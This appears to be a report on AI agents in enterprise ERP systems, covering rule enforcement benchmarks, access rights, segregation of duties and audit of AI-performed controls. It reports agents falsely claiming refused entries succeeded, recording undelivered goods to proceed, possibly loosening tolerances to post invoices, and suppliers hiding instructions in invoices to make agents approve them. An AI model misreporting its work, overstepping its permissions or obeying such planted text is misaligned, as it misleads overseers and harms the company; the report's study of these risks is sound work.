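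All three researchers on the case study worked at Agentic Labs, which also funded ERP-Bench. A company that builds tests may benefit when current agents fail them, but the tasks, grader and code are public, so others can check the results. The published scores cover models available in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

### The same rule as text and as code

Several experiments from 2026 gave agents a written rule and compared the results with software that enforced it. None used a commercial ERP system, but one is close to purchasing. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents projects with steps such as obtaining an insurance certificate, requesting quotes and choosing a vendor. The agent had to do each step once, in a permitted order, and skip any that the user cancelled. The same model, Qwen3-235B,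 worked under four arrangements:

| What the agent had | Projects completed without error |
|---|---|
| Written plan and the conversation | 38% |
| Also an accurate checklist of finished steps | 55% |
| Instead of the checklist, a direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instructions, and software that refused forbidden entries | 98% |

In one example, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent with the checklist replied that the step was marked as done, then booked the certificate again. In purchasing, the same mistake would create a duplicate order.

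When the model reasoned before each reply, the gaps shrank and the last two arrangements no longer differed significantly. Enforcement also depends on the software correctly identifying when an action is due. In another test, where the software had to determine this from free text, a smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses an airline test in which simulated customers ask to change or cancel bookings. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids, much as Odoo saved the late orders. The researchers left the policy in the agent's instructions and added four coded checks that ran before each change. Success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent with GPT-4o mini, and a repetition with new runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success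 rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the uncertainty range for the gain reaches almost to zero.

Without the added checks, 78 percent of GPT-4o mini's failures left wrong records and no error message. The added checks made little difference in a retail version of the test, where the tools already refused forbidden changes.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent broke rules rather than how often it completed tasks. When the agent had only the written policy, 66.3 percent of its changes to airline records violated it, or 36.8 percent under a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation. Coded checks reduced the figure under the strict reading to 2.6 percent. In the retail test, they reduced violations from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

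*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also kept the written policy for both groups. Yu and colleagues report that enforcement there raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90, though on only six selected tasks. The airline results may overstate the benefit of enforcement, because the right response to some requests is to change nothing. Rana and Ivanov note that in an earlier version of the test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks.

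The coded rules also had faults. Yu and colleagues used an AI model to turn the written policy into rules, and their checking program repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts as unworkable. One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything, which blocked the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand was right only 5 percent of the time when it blocked a change.

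Agents sometimes follow written rules well. In a test of banking conduct, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that agents with the full manual in their instructions never broke rules about the order of steps, such as confirming a customer's identity before disclosing information. Agents that had to search the manual broke them five times in 144 conversations. Across all the rules, the searching agents committed violations in 17.1 percent of conversations when the search missed the relevant section and in 10.3 percent when it found one. Policies in Odoo's internal notes carry a similar risk, because the agent has to find them before it can follow them.

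Written rules are less dependable when the agent lacks the facts needed to apply them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), general rules in the instructions cut violations from 95.3 to 40.7 percent of risky cases, but the agents could not see the details that decided whether a rule applied. The effect of written rules also varies by model. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of security incident response, the same policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 and greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

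Companies still have reason to write a rule down when software enforces it. In *ReguSim* (2026), agents traded shares under stock exchange rules. When software enforced the rules, it rejected 33.2 percent of orders if the agents didn't have the text and 24.2 percent if they did. With the text but no enforcement, 24.5 percent of orders broke the rules and would have gone through. The text led agents to attempt fewer bad orders, and the software stopped the ones they still attempted. In a company, each rejected order could also mean a delay or a message for someone to read.

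An agent may report that an entry went through even when the software refused it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 newer models on 41 office tasks, each containing something that could lead the agent into misconduct. In one task, a user asked the agent to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The software refused the note, but the agent told the clinic that the record had been updated.

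All 19 models made false claims at least once. The four best, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed some violation in 22 to 24 percent of the runs they answered. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower because the designers built a temptation into every task. A company can avoid relying on the agent's own report by having the ERP system send refused entries directly to a person.

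## How AI agents reach SAP, Oracle and Microsoft systems, and which checks apply

The agents in the Odoo experiments logged in with ordinary credentials and wrote scripts or used the normal screens. Microsoft, SAP and Oracle now build connections for agents, and all three say an agent can do only what its account or user is allowed to do. But a permission check doesn't compare the price on an invoice with the price on the order, and whether the system makes that comparison can depend on how the invoice enters it.

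### What agents can read and post

Microsoft's server for Dynamics 365 gives AI agents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. According to Microsoft, data tools create, read, change and delete records, and form tools open a page, fill in fields and press buttons without displaying a screen. Action tools run code that a developer has prepared for agents. Together, these tools cover nearly everything a person can do in the application.

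The server doesn't handle attachments, so an agent that relies on it can't read the supplier's PDF attached to an invoice. The agent needs another source for the billed figures, because if it copies them from the purchase order, the match can't detect a difference between what was ordered and what was billed.

An earlier version of the server, which Microsoft is retiring in 2026, had 13 narrow tools, such as "Find approved vendors" and "Match invoice". An administrator could read that list and know what an agent could do. Microsoft explains that adding the new version to an agent gives the agent every tool, and that the agent's security role limits what it can do. Andre Arnaud de Calavon, an outside specialist quoted by MSDynamicsWorld, called the new version "mind-blowing" but found the preview slow and inconsistent.

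SAP's agents are part of Joule, its AI assistant. They use "skills", fixed actions that retrieve data or trigger a transaction (SAP, 2026). Some agents only advise. According to SAP, one suggests the correct tax on an invoice, and another flags hidden contract fees before anyone approves the invoice.

Agents from other companies face more restrictions. Under a policy published in April 2026, SAP (2026) lets autonomous agents use its APIs only through architectures it endorses. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urges customers to push back and describes the policy as a strategy tied to a product line. SAP replies that customers may use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture based on open protocols. Whatever SAP's commercial motive, limiting the routes agents can use would give a company fewer routes to test.

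Oracle's Payables Agent, part of its Fusion cloud software, does the most accounting work of the agents described here. Oracle says the agent takes in invoices from email, supplier portals and electronic feeds, matches them to orders and receipts, creates the accounting entries and routes the invoices for approval or payment. Customers can also build their own agents in Oracle's AI Agent Studio.

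### One overpriced invoice on four routes

Fabrikam, a fictional company in Microsoft's examples, ordered five machines at 8,000 each and accepts a unit price up to 8 percent above the order price. Suppose the supplier bills 8,800 per machine, 4,000 too much in all. The unit price is 10 percent too high and fails the check, but the line total passes because its tolerance is looser. Suppose also that Fabrikam requires approval before anyone posts an invoice with a discrepancy.

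A clerk who enters the invoice on screen sees the failed match and can't post without approval. An agent with form tools uses the same fields and buttons, so it should be stopped too. However, Microsoft's *Vendor invoice center workspace overview* describes a workspace that offers an "Accept price discrepancy" button on such invoices, controlled by a company setting. If the button is available to the agent's role, the agent can approve the discrepancy without a second person.

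If Fabrikam allowed posting with a warning, the agent might not notice the warning. Dynamics 365 marks a discrepancy with an icon, and Microsoft lists images among the controls agents can't use. Microsoft doesn't say whether the icon reaches the agent in some other form.

Programs can use a **published API** to create invoice records in Dynamics 365. The API works through data entities, which present the system's tables to other software. Microsoft states that checks defined on the underlying table run on every insert or update made this way, and that a failed check stops the change. A programmer can turn off the separate checks on individual fields. But 8,800 is a valid price, so checks of this kind would probably not reject the record.

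Saving the record doesn't post the invoice. If the agent then posts it through the form tools, the system should apply the same matching check as it does for the clerk. If the agent uses an action tool, the outcome depends on the developer's code, which the developer should test with an invoice above tolerance.

According to Oracle A-Team, Oracle Fusion checks the user's roles, privileges and data access on each API request. These checks would stop an agent that has no right to enter invoices, but they wouldn't stop an authorized agent from entering an invoice for 8,800 instead of 8,000.

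Fabrikam could load the invoice through a bulk import, in a file with hundreds of others. The import uses data entities, so the table checks run. Dynamics 365 can also compare the total in the file with its own calculated total, according to Microsoft's *Vendor invoice automation*. Both are 44,000, so the invoice passes. This comparison catches scanning errors but not overcharges.

A background process then looks hourly or daily for receipts to match with the billed quantity. It finds the receipt for the five machines, so the quantity now matches, but the price is still wrong. For invoices outside the automated approval process, the software updates the match result when someone opens the invoice, according to Microsoft's *Submit invoices to the workflow system and match product receipt lines*. A company that automatically submits imported invoices for approval should therefore import an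 overpriced one to test whether the failed match stops it and, if not, whether the approver sees the failure.

Even a simpler check, such as the one for duplicate invoices, can work differently during import from one Oracle product to another. Oracle's support note *Invoices Stuck in ap_invoices_interface Table with Duplicate Invoice Rejected Status* describes Fusion rejecting duplicates during import. *Payables Open Interface (APXIIMPT) is Importing Invoices with Duplicate Invoice Numbers*, also from Oracle, describes the import program in the older E-Business Suite accepting them. SAP configures its duplicate messages separately for automatic entry, so duplicates could get through there too.

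Microsoft's guarantee covers changes made through data entities. A program that writes a row straight into the database would probably skip the match and the approval rules, because both are part of the application, and could mark the invoice as approved. An agent can't do this through Microsoft's MCP server, whose SQL tool only finds and reads records. It would need the database password, which a company might leave on a machine where the agent runs scripts.

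| Route into Dynamics 365 | Checks Microsoft describes | What the company should test |
|---|---|---|
| Screens or form tools | Access rights, match, approval of discrepancies | Whether the agent can accept its own discrepancy or overlook a warning |
| API (data entities) | Access rights, table checks | Whether the match runs before posting |
| Bulk import | Table checks, file total against calculated total, matching to receipts | Whether a price failure stops the invoice |
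| Direct database write | None | Who has the password |

SAP (2026) states that Joule agents are subject to the same authorizations, approval workflows and logs as people. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. SAP gives no test results and doesn't mention tolerances or duplicate checks.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act with the access rights of the person who runs it. Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls* gives the example of John Smith, a manager who asks an agent about an employee, Jessica Lee. The agent requests her record with John's credentials. Fusion checks what John may see and returns the record because she reports to him. If he asked about someone else's employee, Fusion would deny the request, as it would without the agent.

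SAP combines this with a separate identity for each agent. An agent working for a user gets only a subset of that user's rights, and the log records the agent, the user who delegated the task and any blocked attempts. In mid-2026, SAP still lacked a dedicated checkpoint between an agent and its tools, which SAP's *Agent Identity* lists as scheduled for the second half of the year. The application that receives the request still applies its normal authorization checks.

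Letting an agent use its user's permissions is easy to understand, but those permissions can be broader than the task requires. A finance director who asks an agent to summarize overdue invoices may also give it the right to approve them.

An agent with its own account can have much narrower rights. Microsoft (2026) offers such accounts in public preview for Dataverse, the database behind many of its business applications, and advises customers to give each agent a dedicated role with only the permissions it needs. A separate account also lets administrators tell the agent's changes from a salesperson's. The agent's rights can still grow unnoticed, because Microsoft lets an agent's user account join groups, including groups that add members by rule, and inherit their permissions.

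An agent with its own account can also do things that the person instructing it can't. A clerk who isn't allowed to record goods receipts could ask a receiving agent to record one. The agent's account has permission, so the system accepts the entry unless something also checks the clerk's permissions.

Segregation of duties can fail when one person instructs several agents. Suppose one agent records receipts from delivery emails, another enters invoices, and Maria in accounts instructs both. A review of the two agents' accounts finds no conflict. But Maria can have one agent record a delivery that never came and the other enter an invoice for it, and the three-way match will pass as long as a buyer has placed an order.

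SAP's subset rule prevents this in some cases. If U is the set of Maria's own rights, and A₁ and A₂ are the rights of her two agents, then

A₁ ⊆ U and A₂ ⊆ U together imply A₁ ∪ A₂ ⊆ U

Agents that act with a user's own rights can't jointly do anything the user couldn't do alone, so a review that finds no conflict in the user's rights covers them too. That limit doesn't apply to agents with their own accounts or to agents that run on a schedule under a service account (an account that belongs to no particular person). For those, a company has to combine the rights of every agent a person can instruct with the person's own rights and check the total for conflicts.

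A person's total access should include the access of any agent whose instructions they can edit. Oracle therefore advises companies to separate the rights to build an agent, run it and use its service account. Oracle's agents can also start when an email arrives, so someone outside the company might be able to influence what they do.

### Conflicts across several systems

Reviewing each system separately can miss problems that develop across several. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in Salesforce, Oracle, SAP and Workday. The Salesforce agent closed deals, the Oracle agent recorded the revenue, the SAP agent bought outside services to fulfill the contracts, and the Workday agent raised commissions. Each agent had suitable permissions and passed every access review. After nine months,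 an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission was larger than the profit margin.

In a hypothetical example, a $100,000 deal needs $92,000 of outside services, which leaves a margin of $8,000. A 10 percent commission on the deal is $10,000, so the company loses $2,000. Salesforce, Oracle, SAP and Workday could each process their part correctly without any of them comparing the commission with the margin.

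Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on these risks. They don't name the company, and their example may be hypothetical. Four departments with separate systems could make the same mistake without AI, but people at the handoffs might have noticed that the cost of the services was using up the profit, and the agents had replaced most of those people. PwC recommends a shared identifier that follows each transaction through every system, and a review of duties across the whole chain. A rule that puts any commission above the deal's margin on hold would also have worked, but someone would have had to foresee the problem.

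### Rights to change the settings

The checks on invoices limit an agent that can only enter them. Fabrikam's overpriced invoice fails the match, so the worst outcome on that invoice is that somebody wrongly approves a 4,000 overcharge. An agent that can raise the tolerance from 8 to 10 percent can make that invoice pass, along with every other invoice overpriced by up to 10 percent. On purchases of 10 million a year, the extra two points would allow up to 200,000 more in overcharges.

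An agent could change the tolerance without a dishonest motive. In the Odoo experiments, an agent recorded deliveries that hadn't arrived so that it could continue with production. If someone tells an agent to get an invoice posted and it has access to the tolerance page, it may treat changing the number as the next step. The tolerance would then stay at 10 percent after the task ended.

Rights to change supplier records and message settings carry a similar risk. An agent with these rights could redirect a supplier's payments, switch off the duplicate check for that supplier, or turn a block into a warning for every user.

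Microsoft blocks its MCP server from some administrative forms, including those for user accounts, role assignments, separation-of-duties rules and feature management. The list of blocked forms doesn't include the accounts payable parameters form, where a company sets its matching policy, as Microsoft's *Use workflow and product match receipts* shows. So an agent whose role includes that form could switch off three-way matching. The list covers only forms, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the data tools can still reach the records behind them.

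In Oracle's Payables Agent, staff can change a control by describing a company procedure in plain language. The software turns the description into a rule, according to Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*. Someone might write "ignore small differences from regular suppliers" and get a much looser rule than they intended. Oracle has separate privileges for managing these rules and for clearing flagged invoices. A company should give them to different people, and test each new rule with invoices on both sides of its limit.

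Agents that can grant access rights have the most power. Infosys (2026) publishes a template for a Joule agent that creates SAP users, assigns roles, resets passwords and unlocks accounts. Anyone who could mislead such an agent might obtain roles that segregation of duties is meant to keep apart. *Simplify Oracle Fusion Role Reviews with AI Agent*, from the consultancy Doyensys, describes a safer design in which the agent only looks up a user's roles. For administrative agents in general, TTEC Digital's *Selecting & securing the right MCP server for Dynamics 365* recommends keeping configuration lookup separate from configuration change.

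### What agents do without approval

Most of the public accounts describe tests, previews and demonstrations, and they come largely from vendors.

| Agent | What it does by itself | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's Payables Agent | Enters invoices and sends those it hasn't flagged on for validation | Flagged invoices, and final approval in Oracle's demonstration |
| A Joule agent for handling tickets | Researches the problem and narrows down the options | The decision, and any email to the customer |
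| Microsoft's sales example (preview) | Researches leads and updates their status | The outreach it sends |

The information on Oracle's demonstration comes from Oracle, and on the Joule agent from SAPinsider.

Approval settings in the agent offer limited protection. Oracle says that changes made by an agent "can require approval", and Doyensys' instructions treat approval as an option that the builder can leave off for each tool. An approval rule in the ERP system is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's builder. SAP PRESS's *Nine Elements of Future ERP AI Automation* recommends that an agent also simulate an action's effect before asking for approval, a preview that Citibank's approver did not have for the Revlon payment.

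There is little independent evidence on how well these agents work. The *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the SAP user group ASUG, reports that about 20 customers had tested a trial version of SAP's MCP Gateway, which turns a company's existing APIs into tools for agents. None had gone live on the general release when it came out in mid-2026.

Customers have reported faults in Oracle's Payables Agent. On the *Payables Agent* forum, one describes duplicate invoices that appeared after staff trained the agent on an invoice already in the system. Another describes a hold on an invoice even though the agent had correctly identified its only line. In *Payables IDR Agent*, a customer testing the software corrected the supplier's name, but the agent kept choosing the old, wrong supplier on new invoices.

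An unnecessary hold takes some of a clerk's time. A wrong supplier is more serious because the payment could go to another company. Oracle says the agent stops duplicate and suspicious invoices before payment. These reports don't disprove that, since customers rarely post about invoices that went through correctly. But they do give a company good reason to run its own trial, including duplicates and similarly named suppliers, before it lets unflagged invoices through without a human check.

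## When an AI model performs the control itself

Oracle's Payables Agent decides which invoices a person needs to look at, so it performs part of a control as well as entering transactions. Other companies use generative AI, which produces text or other content from written instructions (a prompt), to match invoices and review accounting entries. Auditors can test a fixed program lightly because it treats identical invoices the same way. A generative model may give different answers to the same question, and an auditor can't read its code to find the rule it uses to accept an invoice.

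Finance departments are adopting AI quickly, but much of the use is still experimental. *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) cites a March 2026 KPMG survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders, in which 75 percent reported active use of AI in finance, up from 30 percent in 2024. Only 42 percent called their organizations fully "assurance ready", roughly meaning prepared for an auditor's questions. In KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026), 55 percent of about 3,900 audit and risk leaders described their finance department as just starting or running pilots.

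### COSO's guidance on relying on AI

Most US companies assess their internal control with a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO released guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026 (COSO, 2026). The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs checking, because a model can be "confidently wrong".

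They want each AI tool to have a named owner, and they want companies to manage prompts like other system settings, with version history, change approval and a way to restore the previous version. Whoever configures the AI should not also approve its output. Before any of this, a company should ask whether it needs generative AI, since a fixed program is sometimes more reliable and less risky.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Emett and colleagues define reliance as depending on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In their example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's result. The company isn't relying on the AI if the AI only suggests matches, and the person responsible repeats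 the matching on all or some of the items and documents the review.

A company that relies on AI should document the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. Without that evidence, a manager may approve an entry based only on the model's conclusion. If the model misreads a $1,200 invoice as $12,000 and reports that it agrees with a $12,000 entry, the manager sees only the reported agreement and can't detect the error from it.

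The example doesn't quite fit the definition. Someone who repeats 60 matches out of 100,000 still depends on the AI for the other 99,940, yet the example would count this as no reliance. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for auditors by the accounting firm BDO, defines reliance as using the output without "sufficiently" repeating or independently validating the work. This definition is vaguer but more useful, because it makes the size of the sample matter. BDO adds that IT general controls become much more important when a company relies on AI.

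### An agent and a program doing the same match

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes an agent that performs a three-way match on information in several formats, following business rules that a user or another agent gives it as instructions. The ordinary matching program makes the same comparison very differently.

| | Fixed program | Agent with written rules |
|---|---|---|
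| Where the 5 percent tolerance is | In a setting that the code reads | In a sentence of the prompt |
| What it can compare | Fields in the order, receipt and invoice | Also emails, scans and delivery notes |
| The same invoice twice | Same result | Possibly different results |
| What can alter the result | Code, settings and stored data | Also the model, the prompt and the wording of the documents |

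Suppose a supplier bills for "4 pallets of 50" against an order for 200 tires. Unless someone has set up the unit conversion, the program compares 4 with 200 and holds the invoice, while the agent can work out that the quantities agree. But if the supplier charges $106 for an item ordered at $100 and claims in a note on the invoice that the buyer accepted a price increase, the program flags the price regardless, while the agent may take the note as permission.

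KPMG also describes a larger arrangement in which one agent delegates matching, researching discrepancies and emailing suppliers to other agents, then sends the resolved case to a person for approval. The approver sees a problem that the agents have already explained. KPMG warns that agents may accept one another's mistakes because checking them isn't part of their task, and that if they all use the same model, one flaw can affect them all. Similarly, the three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment all misunderstood the same setting.

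### Applying the benchmarking factors

Benchmarking, in which an auditor relies on an earlier test of an unchanged control, works best when the control matches a defined program, the application is stable and the compilation dates are reliable. A control performed by an AI agent meets these conditions poorly.

When an AI model performs a control, no single program contains the rule. The result of matching an invoice, for example, depends on the model, the prompt, the tools the agent can use and the documents it reads. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's paper on internal control, therefore treats the whole workflow as the control, including the independent checks around the model. KPMG asks companies whether the agent in charge can choose a different model for each task. If it can, the auditor needs a log showing which model matched a particular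 invoice.

Whether a model stays the same depends largely on its vendor. A company may be able to keep using one version for a while, but vendors retire old versions. In one of COSO's examples, an update to a vendor's text recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The company found the problem in a quarterly review and restored the old version within 24 hours, but if the update had come early in the quarter, the tool could have made errors for almost three months before the review.

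A company may not learn about changes to the AI built into its ERP system. Companies usually rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the service provider's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that these reports may not cover the risks of agents. Fulmore noted in August 2026 that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had not yet published guidance on AI in SOC reports.

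A prompt isn't compiled, so it has no compilation date to show whether it has changed. Uniqus Consultech calls an untracked edit to a prompt "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English". A prompt edit can also be harder to test than a changed setting. An administrator who raises a freight tolerance knows which comparison will change. If someone adds "don't hold invoices over freight" to a prompt, the agent might also become more lenient about packaging charges, so the company should repeat all its tests.

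A model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, so a dishonest supplier could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to approve it. Even a complete log of changes would not reveal this, because the prompt, the model and the settings would be the same as on the day of the baseline test. A fixed program is safe from this trick because it only compares the numbers in the invoice fields.

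A model can also produce different results from the same inputs. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, with eight attempts at each task. Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5 percent of the tasks correctly at least once, but no model completed more than 2.6 percent correctly all eight times. Muse Spark therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on at least about 30 tasks, given the same request and files.

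So testing each condition once is not enough for an agent, though a stable setup may still justify somewhat lighter testing. If a company can prove that the same model, prompt and tools ran all year on similar kinds of invoices, the error rate it measured in March is good evidence of the rate in October. That is less true of a clerk, who may be tired in October or may have left. The auditor could therefore treat the agent's work for the year as one population instead of sampling each reviewer and busy period separately, but would still need a proper sample.

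A change in the business would weaken that evidence. In another of COSO's examples, an accounting team's AI process used the pattern of past invoices to record expected expenses. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. The team noticed only when it compared the month's totals with the totals it expected.

### What 99.5 percent accuracy means

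Suppose a model makes the right decision on 99.5 percent of 100,000 invoices a year and gets 500 wrong. If an auditor picks 60 invoices at random, there is about a 74 percent chance (0.995^60) that all 60 are right. At 95 percent confidence, that clean sample would be consistent with an error rate of up to 4.9 percent, or about 4,900 invoices. The auditor would need to examine 598 invoices to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 500 errors.

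The loss depends on the kind of error. If the model holds 500 good invoices, and a clerk needs ten minutes to clear each one, the company loses about 83 hours of work. If it passes 500 invoices with an average overcharge of $200, the company loses $100,000.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. If 1,000 of the 100,000 invoices contain an overcharge and the model misses half of them but makes no other errors, it is still right 99.5 percent of the time. A program that approved every invoice would be right 99 percent of the time. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI models build tools for tasks such as screening supplier invoices, therefore gives equal weight to a tool's accuracy and the share of faulty invoices it flags.

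An auditor testing a model that checks invoices can learn much more from faulty invoices than from random ones. If the model misses half of all overcharges, it has a one in 1,024 chance of catching all ten overcharged invoices in a test. The test invoices have to resemble the real ones, since a model that catches a doubled price may miss a changed unit of measure.

Knowing where errors cluster also helps. The contract-reading tool in COSO's example was accurate on clean PDFs and much less accurate on scanned faxes. If all 500 invoice errors were among 2,500 scanned invoices, 20 percent of the scanned invoices would have errors. A sample of 20 scanned invoices would include at least one error about 99 percent of the time, while the random sample of 60 would still include none about 74 percent of the time.

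### The case for using a model

A fixed match does not help with many of the invoices that take up a clerk's time. Uniqus Consultech lists partial deliveries, unit conversions, invoices without orders and timing differences among the difficult cases. For a consultant's bill, a model could compare the timesheets with the contract, which a three-way match cannot do. The model could also look into why a cleaning-fluid invoice has no purchase order.

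A model can also read all 100,000 invoices, while a person might review only 60. Sue King, who leads KPMG's US work on Sarbanes-Oxley, argued at the firm's April webcast that finance departments should analyze all their transactions because outside auditors are moving away from samples. Full coverage is useful even if the model misses many overcharges. A model that reads every invoice and catches half the overcharges will find 500 of the 1,000 in the example, while a perfect reviewer who checks 60 random invoices will find less than one on average.

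People also make many mistakes. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six models, lawyers and other reviewers checked 50 law firm invoices against written billing guidelines. A panel of nine experienced reviewers decided the correct answers.

| Reviewer | Right decision on the invoice | Score on individual charges | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 81% | 9 seconds |
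| GPT-4o | 92% | 63% | 4 seconds |
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 43% | 195 seconds |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 37% | 317 seconds |

The score on individual charges combines the share of bad charges a reviewer found with the share of flagged charges that were bad. All six models beat all three groups of people on both measures.

Whitehouse and colleagues work for Onit, which sells legal software. They refined the prompts repeatedly to improve the results, and if they did so on the same 50 invoices, the scores are too high. With only 50 invoices, a score of 92 percent is also consistent with a true figure from about 81 to 97 percent. The human reviewers had only the invoice and the guidelines, whereas they would normally know something about the case. Members of the panel often disagreed with each other about why a charge broke the rules.

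I still expect the finding that people were unreliable to hold in many accounts departments, given what hospitals have found about second checks. But a model can outperform the available reviewers and still be a weak control, since an 8 percent error rate on 100,000 invoices means 8,000 wrong decisions.

### How models do on accounting tests

The 2026 tests of broader accounting work are less encouraging. For *APEX-Accounting*, 42 accounting experts wrote month-end tasks for ten invented companies, such as reconciling two sets of records or posting suppliers' bills. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria overall and 59.4 percent on reconciliations. For 58 percent of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

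Benchek and colleagues made the tasks harder than average by keeping those on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so a company's routine invoices would produce better results. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the scores. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found that none came from the use of tools. Most were errors of reasoning, often after the model had found the right documents. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted money. An agent that accepts a supplier's note as approval for a higher price would make the same mistake.

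In another task, the model had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it had paid on behalf of clients. Muse Spark 1.1 found that the ledger and the accounts both showed a balance of zero, and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of such costs in the wrong account, so they were missing from both records and comparing the two could not reveal the error.

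Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *FinBalance* (2026), models turn a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts into accounting entries and a balance sheet, and must report contradictions between the documents. The best model got the final balance sheet exactly right 46 percent of the time. *CFAgentBench* (2026) covers finance work at construction companies. Three models with publicly available weights did very badly on six tasks that involved coding invoices and holding payments because of insurance certificates. A fixed rule could handle part of that work by comparing the certificate's expiry date with the payment date. *CFAgentBench* also reports that the way its test software passed commands to the models affected some scores, so a low score does not always mean that a model can't do the work.

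Vendors quote much higher figures. Fulmore, an accounting professor, treats claims of 90 percent match rates as marketing until a customer reproduces them with its own data. A match rate also doesn't measure whether the matches are correct. If a model matches 90,000 of 100,000 invoices, the company still doesn't know how many of the 90,000 the model should have held.

### Keeping a fixed check in place

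A company can let a model read the documents and leave the comparison to a program. In Uniqus Consultech's design for payables, an agent reads the invoice, extracts the figures and proposes a match. Separate matching and tolerance checks, which the agent cannot alter, then release routine invoices for payment, and exceptions go to people. The agent does not have permission to change supplier records.

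In the tire example, the model would convert "4 pallets of 50" to 200, and the program would then compare 200 with the 190 in the receipt and hold the invoice. The fixed check also limits the cost of a misreading. Whatever quantity the model extracts, the company pays only for goods that a buyer ordered and the warehouse recorded, at no more than the order price plus the tolerance. A misread invoice number or supplier can still cause harm, because the match compares only quantities and prices.

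This division also reduces the auditor's work, because the auditor can test the matching program once for each condition and needs a larger sample only for the model's reading of invoices. A program can easily catch some reading errors, for example by multiplying the extracted quantity by the price and comparing the result with the invoice total.

Sage Intacct's *Intelligent 3-way matching with AP Automation* describes a similar commercial product. AI pairs each invoice line with a line on the order and the receipt, a tolerance filters out minor differences, and a person reviews the rest. If the order price is $5 and the supplier charges $8, the reviewer sees the discrepancy and can edit the transaction or post it anyway. An auditor would first need to know whether the model or a fixed rule compares the prices, and Sage doesn't explain this.

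COSO's guidance includes a design that gives the model more authority. An agent posts a reconciliation by itself only if its confidence score is above a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and a new sample afterwards. The weak point is that the model produces the score and may score a misread invoice as highly as one it read correctly. The company therefore needs to sample the items the agent posts by itself, since nobody otherwise reviews them.

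Emett and colleagues also suggest comparing the output of several models, which helps if the models make different mistakes. In *APEX-Accounting*, however, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the company's total, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same wrong cost figure from the same source. A fixed recalculation is a better second check when the answer is a matter of arithmetic.

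Some decisions can't be settled by calculation, such as whether a consultant's work was worth the fee. A person has to review these, and needs to see more than the model's conclusion. Uniqus Consultech asks who is exercising judgment when an agent both proposes an entry and writes the explanation the reviewer reads. A reviewer who reads the contract before the explanation is better able to disagree with the agent.

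### What US regulators have said

US regulators have mostly discussed AI without writing new rules for controls that use it. On November 12, 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said that audit firms needed clear, principle-based guidance on validating and documenting AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Her remark was about the tools auditors use themselves.

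In 2026 the PCAOB asked for public comments on its priorities, with a deadline of May 15. Board member George Botic invited views on updating audit standards as companies and auditors use more AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported on May 19 that dozens of letters put AI near the top of the list of priorities. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reported on September 22 that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, expected AI to strengthen accounting but thought it could do only part of an auditor's job.

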